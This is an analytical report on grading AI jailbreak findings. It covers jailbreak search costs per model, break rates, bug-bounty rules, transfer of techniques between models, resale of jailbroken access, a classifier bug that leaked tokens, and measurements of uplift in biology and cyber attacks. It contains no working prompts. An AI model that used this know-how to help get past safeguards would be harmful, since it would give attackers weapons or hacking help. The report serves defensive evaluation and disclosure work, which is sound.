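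FAR.AI tested the candidate techniques on 360 harmful requests, split equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. If at least half succeeded, it tried 24 more, and if at least half succeeded again, it tried all 72 in that domain. FAR.AI called a technique universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of them, though bug-bounty programmes may define the term differently.

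| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both sets did well in the same domains, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3 but was no harder to break in the other four domains.

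The headline prices are simply what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. For a more realistic estimate, Timm and colleagues modelled an attacker who needs only one:

*cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works*

This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a technique that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time. The calculation also counts near-copies of a technique for less than separate discoveries.

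In the four domains where universal jailbreaks were found, the estimated cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the attacker skips the quick first test, the estimates are $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Grok is cheaper to jailbreak in both cases, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single estimate.

The figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound that depends on how many candidates FAR.AI tried. By the 3/n rule, if none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The building blocks allow over 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them could still work.

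No technique was universal in biology on any of these four models, but the judge's errors may partly explain this. The judge missed a third of the real successes in biology, so a technique that worked on every biology request would have scored only 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. Reaching the threshold was still possible, as ten techniques did on Grok 4.3. But finding no universal techniques in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the judge missed only 11% of real successes.

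FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. This goes beyond the technical report, where $58 is the average cost of finding a technique that is universal in at least one domain.

The prices also cover only API credits (what the developer charges for using the model) and assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI fixed the attacks in advance, apart from some scripted follow-up messages. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said this was deliberately not the hardest possible test, because real attackers can study a refusal and adjust. That probably explains why the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 while FAR.AI found none in GPT-5.6 Sol. A good result on the leaderboard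 means a model resists cheap, widely available methods, which is what FAR.AI set out to test.

### Gray Swan's break rates

By December 2026 OpenAI and Google had released newer models than the ones in FAR.AI's July results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, covers several of them. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards:

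| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, but the gap looks much smaller than on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Gray Swan counts individual breaks, while FAR.AI looks for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most requests in a domain. A model can have a break rate of a few percent without having a universal jailbreak, and a single universal jailbreak can be serious even if most other attacks fail.

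Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymised models and adapt their attacks as they go. The competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026 had 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The results also show how misleading it can be to assume that attempts are independent. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who made 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant made more than 1,200 attempts, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded. Some of the others probably gave up early, but skill must also have varied widely. An average break rate therefore overstates a typical user's chance of success and understates a skilled user's.

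A developer can lower a model's break rate by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that guards against this by also measuring how often models answer harmless requests. Anyone who uses a break rate to judge safeguards should look at both figures.

### Finding a technique and reusing it

Expert hours and FAR.AI's prices both measure what it takes to find a technique, but reusing it can take far less. If a technique costs F dollars to find and r dollars per use, its average cost over N uses is F/N + r dollars per use. A technique that costs $14,200 to find and $1 to use averages about $15 per use over a thousand uses, and people who get it from someone else may pay none of the $14,200.

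Publication is the quickest way for that to happen, because it makes a technique highly discoverable (easy for attackers to find or obtain). The 10-minute jailbreak in the UK institute's comparison was quick because someone had already published the weakness.

However, publication also informs the developer. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. On a hosted model, a published technique may take almost no effort to use until the developer patches it, after which attackers have to adapt it. On an open-weight model, it stays easy to use because the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

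Resale lowers the skill needed further. An August 2026 report described people reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Buyers do not need to know the technique, so the expert hours behind it are no longer a barrier. A resold jailbreak can also keep working longer than a published one, because the seller has a reason to keep the prompts secret, making it harder for the developer to obtain and patch them. But if many customers' requests pass through a few accounts, monitoring is more likely to detect them.

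It is hard to say how to grade a technique that is difficult to find but easy to reuse. There is a good case for treating it as low risk at first. If a researcher spent weeks finding it and told only the developer, few attackers are likely to have it, and the developer may have time for a careful fix. Treating every such report as an emergency would also penalise developers for the expert testing that finds these techniques.

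The difficulty of reproducing a jailbreak protects users only while the technique stays secret, which the developer cannot control. Another team may find the same weakness independently, or someone may leak it. State-backed groups can put in weeks of expert work anyway. A low grade could suddenly become wrong even if neither the technique nor the model changes.

A sensible compromise is to grade a jailbreak mainly on how easy it is to reuse, and to decide how urgently to act based on how easy it is to discover. The developer can search its logs for earlier uses to see whether anyone else already has the technique. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it can search recent traffic. If the technique then appears on a forum or for sale, the developer should reassess it the same day. The industry seems to be moving towards counting ease of use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across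 capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in November 2026 that considers how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, along with its scope and the capability it adds.

Some techniques take a lot of work every time they are used. Moussouris described several manual steps between Fable 5's output and the test scripts that the Amazon researchers produced. If an attacker had to repeat those steps for each new piece of software, publishing the technique would have helped only people who already had the skill, but it would have helped many more if someone could automate the steps once. A timed test in which someone who had not worked on the original finding repeated the technique on unfamiliar code would have shown which was true.

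## Measuring breadth across tasks and across models

A success rate covers only the requests and the model tested, so the developer also needs to know how many other requests and models the technique works on. A technique has breadth if it unblocks many harmful tasks in one model, and transfer if it works on many models. People use the word "universal" for both.

A technique can work on many tasks but transfer poorly between models, or the reverse. For example, 63 of FAR.AI's random candidates were universal on Grok 4.5 but only 18 were on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 45 were universal on Grok but not on Gemini. Conversely, a technique that got every leading model to write exploits for one type of software flaw, and failed on everything else, would transfer well but have little breadth.

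Finding a similar ability in other models doesn't show that a jailbreak transfers to them. When Anthropic reproduced the Amazon findings on weaker models, it showed what those models can do. This isn't evidence that Amazon's technique would get past their safeguards, because there is nothing to bypass when a model already answers the request.

### Working definitions

Most testers use "universal" to mean breadth. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and produces detailed, specific answers. The company has in mind an attacker without expertise who wants to carry out a complex scientific process. This attacker cannot check the model's answers, so the technique has to be reliable. They need help at many steps, so it has to work on most questions, and they need instructions rather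 than general knowledge, so the answers have to be detailed.

Davies also ties the term to harmful processes that need many interactions with the model, not to a single toxic reply. FAR.AI quantifies the same idea with its 75% threshold. For cybersecurity, Anthropic proposes counting the distinct targets, tasks and types of attack on which a technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

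Under most of these definitions, a jailbreak can be universal in one domain and useless in another. According to Timm and colleagues, most of the universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found by random search worked in only one domain, while more of the expert's jailbreaks worked in at least three. A report that calls a jailbreak universal should therefore name the domains where it works.

### What the bounties asked and found

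Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders bounties for finding universal jailbreaks. Each company tests for universality with a fixed list of dangerous questions.

For its first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a prize of up to $15,000. Anthropic estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours trying. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When Anthropic required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got answers to more than six.

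That result makes the safeguards look somewhat better than they were, partly because the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did. One report also appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, until Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding this report makes sense for judging the classifier, but an attacker would still have received the text.

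In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to public testing with eight questions. Four people got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company then returned to invited testers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it gives no results. The participants moved to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

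In its more recent campaigns, Anthropic used eight questions and paid more for each one answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000. An answer passes if it earns at least half the score of an unguarded model. Anthropic's count of attempts excludes participants whose requests the classifier refused 5% of the time or less, since they may have joined for free access to the model. Counting ordinary use could make the safeguards look more thoroughly tested than they were.

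OpenAI's bounties have stricter rules. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI was therefore willing to pay two and a half times as much for one broad technique as for several narrower ones that produced the same answers.

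OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also had ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five biology questions and required that the prompt not trigger moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models and raised the prize to $50,000. None of these announcements reports a result, and participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public learns of a success only if OpenAI publishes it.

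### How the questions and the pass mark affect the result

The same technique can be universal under one set of rules and fail under another. Suppose a technique works on a certain share of requests, successes are independent, and the tester gets one try at each question. Its chances of passing would be:

| Share of requests on which it works | All ten questions | All five questions | 75% of 72 requests |
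|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 11% | 33% | 88% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% | Over 99% |

A technique that works on 80% of requests would usually pass FAR.AI's test but usually fail either version of OpenAI's. Real participants can retry and improve their prompts, so the table compares how strict the rules are and does not predict how often people win. OpenAI appears to have made its test easier by going from ten questions to five, unless the remaining questions are harder.

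Anthropic's pass mark for a single answer is 50% of the unguarded model's score, so if that model scores 10 points out of 12, an answer needs only 5 to pass. It might earn those 5 points for background and miss the step that an attacker most needs. Because the mark is relative to the model, an answer that just passes gives an attacker more help as models improve.

Half of FAR.AI's requests state a harmful purpose, and the other half are technical requests for information that is harmful in itself. Timm and colleagues left out technical requests that would be innocent without their stated purpose, since a jailbreak could succeed on those just by hiding the purpose. Even so, the outside experts who reviewed the technical requests often disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary industrial work.

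A tester also has to decide how closely related the questions should be. If all ten follow the steps of one process, a pass means the technique could help someone through that process from start to finish. If they cover ten unrelated tasks, a pass means the technique helps with many kinds of harm, but perhaps with only one step of each. FAR.AI spread its technical requests over six topics per domain, so its results are closer to the second kind of evidence.

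### Why breadth matters more when harm takes several steps

A universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than its success rate suggests when an attacker needs help with several steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the chances for each step:

*P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅*

Suppose a narrow jailbreak works 90% of the time on one step of a five-step chain and 5% of the time on each of the other four. It completes the chain with probability 0.9 × 0.05⁴, or about 6 times in a million. A universal jailbreak that works 60% of the time on every step completes it with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The universal jailbreak's average success rate is less than three times as high as the narrow one's (60% compared with 22%), but it completes the chain almost 14,000 times as often.

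Retries narrow this gap:

| Tries allowed per step | Narrow jailbreak completes the chain | Universal jailbreak completes the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 72% |
| 10 | 2.6% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 17% | Over 99% |

However, retries only help an attacker who can recognise a good answer. In cybersecurity, the attacker can often run the code and try again if it fails. Someone without training in biology may not be able to tell a correct protocol from a wrong one, and might discover a mistake only after weeks of failed laboratory work. A narrow jailbreak with a low success rate on the other steps is therefore more useful to a hacker than to a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

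The ranking reverses if the attacker can already do the other four steps, because the narrow jailbreak then succeeds 90% of the time and the universal one only 60%. The attacker might also combine five narrow jailbreaks, each of which works 90% of the time on a different step, and complete the chain 59% of the time. A developer that grades each report separately could rate all five as minor, so Anthropic lets graders raise the grade of a jailbreak that becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings.

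The steps may not be independent either. A technique that gets one request past a classifier will often work on similar requests. If the universal jailbreak works on all five steps 60% of the time and on none otherwise, the attacker completes the chain 60% of the time instead of 8%. But a longer process gives the developer more chances to notice the attacker. If monitoring had a 20% chance of stopping the attacker at each step, only a third of attackers would get through all five undetected, and the original 8% chance of success would fall below 3%.

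The jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 show that a jailbreak can be both broad and effective on long tasks. Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that some of them let the model carry out long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and calls this arguably worse than the Fable 5 finding. Yet the US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release, after a restricted preview, less than a month after its order took Fable 5 offline. The institute's inside access and OpenAI's fixes were reasons to treat the two models differently, but breadth alone would have favored a stricter response to GPT-5.6 than to Fable 5.

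### Evidence that techniques transfer

Small open-weight models are convenient for developing jailbreaks because attackers can study their internal calculations and make unlimited attempts without being banned. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used such models to find strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were much larger, but rarely on Claude 2. These results are out of date, and Anthropic has since reported that its output classifier mitigates this type of attack and several others.

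FAR.AI's results are more recent evidence of transfer between leading models. Of the expert's 500 candidate jailbreaks, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 were universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. The expert had not tuned the candidates to either model. None of the 500 was universal on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

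This suggests that transfer depends heavily on the safeguards of the model under attack. Techniques transferred easily between two weakly defended models but failed on the well-defended ones. But FAR.AI built its candidates mostly from publicly known ideas, which Anthropic and OpenAI have had time to defend against. A new idea might work on every model until developers learn of it.

Timm and colleagues also found that some building blocks raised success rates across both Grok and Gemini and across domains, while others helped only in some cases. Because a technique may need small changes to work on another model, a useful transfer test has two stages. The tester first sends the original prompt to each of the other models, then spends a fixed time, perhaps a day, adapting it to each one. If the original prompt fails on a model but works after a few hours of changes, that model's developer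 still has a problem.

### What transfer implies for the response

Transferability is a clear reason to treat a jailbreak as more serious. A transferable jailbreak exposes more users and systems, and attackers can choose whichever affected model is most capable or least closely monitored. It is also harder to eliminate, because one developer's patch doesn't protect other developers' models.

But transfer weakens the case for restricting any single model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that attackers refused by one model will probably try several, so security depends greatly on the weakest models within reach. FAR.AI's prices show what this means in practice. The table shows how different fixes would have changed the average cost of finding the cheapest universal jailbreak among its four models, assuming each fix brought the model up to the standard of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6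 Sol:

| Models fixed or withdrawn | Cheapest remaining price |
|---|---|
| None | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro only | $58 |
| Grok 4.5 only | $278 |
| Both | Over $14,000 |

By this measure, acting on Gemini alone would not have raised the price, while acting on both models would have raised it more than two hundredfold. The real price was probably lower because the calculation leaves out every other model an attacker could use. The calculation also treats the models as equally useful to an attacker.

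The disagreement depends largely on whether that last assumption is true. Withdrawing a model mostly inconveniences its legitimate users if the technique also works on other, equally capable models. But if the model is far more capable than the rest, withdrawing it removes the most dangerous help available, even if the technique still works on the others. The US administration and Anthropic disagreed on this point in June.

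Developers still need to act when a jailbreak works on many companies' models. If each company treats the others' vulnerability as a reason not to act, the technique keeps working on all of them. The affected developers can avoid this by fixing the problem at about the same time. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and keep the details confidential while the developers worked on fixes. The software industry has coordinated repairs in a similar way since 1988. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to use this agreement more and to publish how much they use it.

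A joint response makes a technique more likely to leak before every developer has patched it, because more people learn about it. One slow developer can also delay the others or leave its own users exposed. Barton-Cooper says that when he reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in October 2025, he got only an automated reply.

Coordinated patches also cannot reach downloaded copies of open-weight models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a single fixed text could get one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to comply with many harmful requests. If a technique works on an open-weight model that is about as capable as the hosted ones, attackers can switch to it even after a perfectly coordinated patch. Coordination helps most when the hosted models are much more capable, because attackers then lose abilities they cannot get from a downloaded copy.

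## Measuring uplift over what attackers already have

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can achieve with a jailbroken model and what the same attacker could achieve without it. The smaller the uplift, the less attackers lose when a developer fixes the jailbreak. A jailbreak can be reliable and broad and require little effort, yet still provide almost no uplift.

### Setting up the comparison

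A tester who wants to measure uplift has to fix several things before starting:

1. **The attacker.** A plain explanation of a common attack may help a novice a great deal and a professional not at all.
2. **The existing tools.** In cybersecurity, Anthropic counts scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed software random input until it fails), public collections of exploits and comparable public resources.
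3. **The task.** The attacker attempts the same task with and without the jailbroken model, with the same time and budget.
4. **What counts as help.** The tester discounts output that only an expert could sort into good and bad.

Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks focuses mostly on experts. It gives the highest uplift score to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. In biology, developers worry more about novices, because far more people lack the training than have it.

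The time needed to sort real findings from false ones can cancel a model's uplift completely. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws in a program, only 5 are real, and an expert needs two hours to check each one. Checking the whole list takes 200 hours, or 40 hours per real flaw. An expert who could find a flaw unaided in 30 hours would be faster without the model. If 50 of the 100 were real, the time would fall to 4 hours per real flaw. A novice who cannot check the list gains little in either case, unless the model can also test its own findings.

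The tester should report the result as an absolute difference as well as a ratio. Raising an attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples it but adds only 3 successes per 1,000 attempts, while raising it from 20% to 40% doubles it and adds 200. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point by comparing a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks with a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, which would be far less bad.

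### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

A jailbreak can stop providing uplift even if it doesn't change. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging tool. The jailbreak would have provided uplift before the flaw became public in December 2021, but not afterward.

A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found it then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same output scores zero for uplift. On Anthropic's scale, a zero for uplift ends the assessment and the finding is classed as informational. A grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the tester compared against, and the developer should repeat the comparison when those tools improve.

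Log4Shell is an easy case because the tools that raised the baseline also helped defenders. Once scanners could detect the flaw, companies could find and repair it in their own systems. The baseline also rises if a rival company releases a model that can find flaws nobody has repaired yet. The next jailbreak to reveal such flaws would also score zero, even though attackers would be better off than before the release.

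Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide which kinds of vulnerability finding Fable 5 should block. It tries to block "high-uplift" finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It is more lenient with the rest, which it considers low-risk, because it thinks knowing about these flaws helps defenders, who can fix them, more than it helps attackers.

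This line is hard to apply in advance. When a user asks for a code review, nobody knows whether the model will find a trivial bug or one that every other model would miss. Anthropic can check afterwards by giving the same code to other models, as it did with the Amazon findings in June. For a fair comparison, the other models need the same instructions and the same number of attempts. If a weaker model finds a flaw after a tester points it to the right file, that does not show it could have found the flaw alone.

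### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

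The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the second group had roughly the access a jailbreak past those classifiers would give. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

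The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

Some of the secondary results favoured the models more clearly. People using the models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

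The trial is good evidence that those models did not provide very large uplift, but weak evidence that they provided none. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The task was too hard for the chosen attacker, which hides uplift just as a task that is too easy would.

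The trial also used models from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available partway through, and developers have released several much stronger generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, so it is a poor reason to give a low grade to a jailbreak of a current model.

Results are very different in tests done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts with only the internet had also been tested on four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

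Both findings can be right, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Computer tests therefore probably overstate how much a jailbreak helps a novice in the laboratory. But Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than novices did with the models' help, so someone more skilled at using them might have benefited more.

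A developer cannot run an eight-week trial for every jailbreak report, but it could run one in advance on the unguarded model, then check how much of that model's performance each jailbreak recovers. Suppose the unguarded model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 30%, and a jailbreak produces answers that experts rate as half as good. The jailbreak's uplift would probably be between 0 and 20 percentage points. It could be close to zero if the answers leave out a step that novices cannot work out for themselves.

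### Why the same jailbreak is worth more on a stronger model

In cybersecurity, testers can let the model carry out the whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards off and no human help. The run counts, times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

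| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Suppose that one jailbreak removed all the cyber safeguards from each of these models. It would not have got an attacker into this network with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have with GPT-6.2 Astra, for less than $200. The uplift would differ even though the technique, its success rate and its breadth were the same. A developer that gave a jailbreak a low grade on an old model should therefore grade it again if it works on the next one.

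Other tests show a more gradual difference. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, had GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. The same full jailbreak would therefore have given an attacker two to four and a half times the success rate on Astra as on Sol for most of these challenges, but no improvement on the most difficult.

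These tests put an upper limit on what a jailbreak could get from each model under the same conditions. A real jailbreak might make the model's answers worse, and it would have to keep working for many hours without the classifiers or monitoring stopping it.

The network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which would have required people to attack the same network with and without them. If a skilled team could have broken in anyway, its uplift would be the time and money it saved.

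Those savings can matter a lot. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, but the tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. A tester who checked only for new capabilities would have recorded no uplift.

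### Turning capability into expected harm

Risk models try to count these effects together. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from a given type of attack by multiplying four factors:

*expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

The uplift is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. A developer could use the same method for a jailbreak, as in this example with invented numbers:

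| Factor | Without the jailbreak | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $5.4 million |

No single factor more than doubles, but the expected harm is more than five times as high. If the developer patched the jailbreak after 30 days, the extra harm would be about $360,000 instead of $4.4 million, assuming attackers kept no advantage afterwards.

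Murray and colleagues built nine such models, covering different kinds of attack. They first broke each attack into steps and used past cases and reports on real attackers to estimate the harm with little or no use of AI. They then estimated how AI would change each factor, given an AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts made these estimates for one of the nine models, and language models simulating experts made them for the rest. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

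In seven of the nine cases, AI from late 2025 increased the expected harm. All four factors contributed, so a grade based only on the chance of success would leave out much of the effect.

The totals are very uncertain. If each factor could be three times too high or too low and the errors were independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine in either direction. Human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The language models generally predicted less uplift than the humans did. According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they gave less weight to high scores on one of the benchmarks because it consists only of hacking puzzles.

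Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their method is more useful for finding where people disagree. In June, Anthropic and the White House could each have written down which factors they thought the jailbreak of Fable 5 had raised, and by how much. They would also have had to agree on what to compare the jailbreak with.

### How weak products lower later grades

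Murray and colleagues compare the present with a world that has almost no AI, while Anthropic compares a jailbreak with whatever is available today, including other companies' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines and notes that developers don't consistently specify which one they use.

A serious problem with a post-AI baseline is that every poorly guarded product lowers the grade of every later jailbreak. Suppose regulators tolerated any jailbreak that raised attackers' abilities by no more than 10%. After ten such steps, attackers would be 2.6 times as capable as at the start, although nobody had broken the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly coming to the boil.

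The baseline is rising quickly as open-weight models improve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A jailbreak that fully unblocked Opus 4.6 for such tasks would therefore have given attackers a new capability in February but very little by June, even if Anthropic had done nothing.

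Cost hardly limits this effect. A long attack simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. But the gap in ability between closed and open-weight models was wider on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI also does not assume that open-weight models will match the large jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026. A tester should therefore compare models on the task that the jailbreak unblocks, because models with similar overall scores can differ greatly on that task.

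A post-AI baseline also lets every company point to its rivals' weaknesses as a reason not to address its own. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers who each independently have an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 96%, so each could claim to add only about 3 percentage points.

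### The case for comparing with what is available now

Those who favour a post-AI baseline reply that restricting one model cannot remove capabilities that others supply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk of an open model as minimal if the model only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum likewise thinks safety frameworks are most valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

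This reply is correct about what a single restriction can achieve if the other model is an equal substitute. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains why a company may misjudge this. The company has to estimate what a competitor's model can do, often from incomplete or exaggerated public information. It also has to estimate how good the competitor's safeguards are, including ones that outsiders cannot see. A company saves money if it gives a rival's safeguards a lower rating, so it has a reason to be careless about both estimates.

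A jailbreak may still do harm when attackers already have an equally capable model. Two models with slightly different strengths can be more dangerous together than either is alone. Some harms also grow with the number of people who can reach a weakly guarded model, so a second such model adds to the damage. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

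### Which baseline a regulator should use

The right baseline depends on what the person using the grade can change. A single developer controls only its own models, so its baseline should include whatever attackers could get elsewhere. A regulator may be able to act on several companies, so it should leave out any hosted model it could also restrict. Counting that model would treat access the regulator could cut off as permanent. It should still count open-weight models that people have already downloaded and hosted models in countries where it has no influence.

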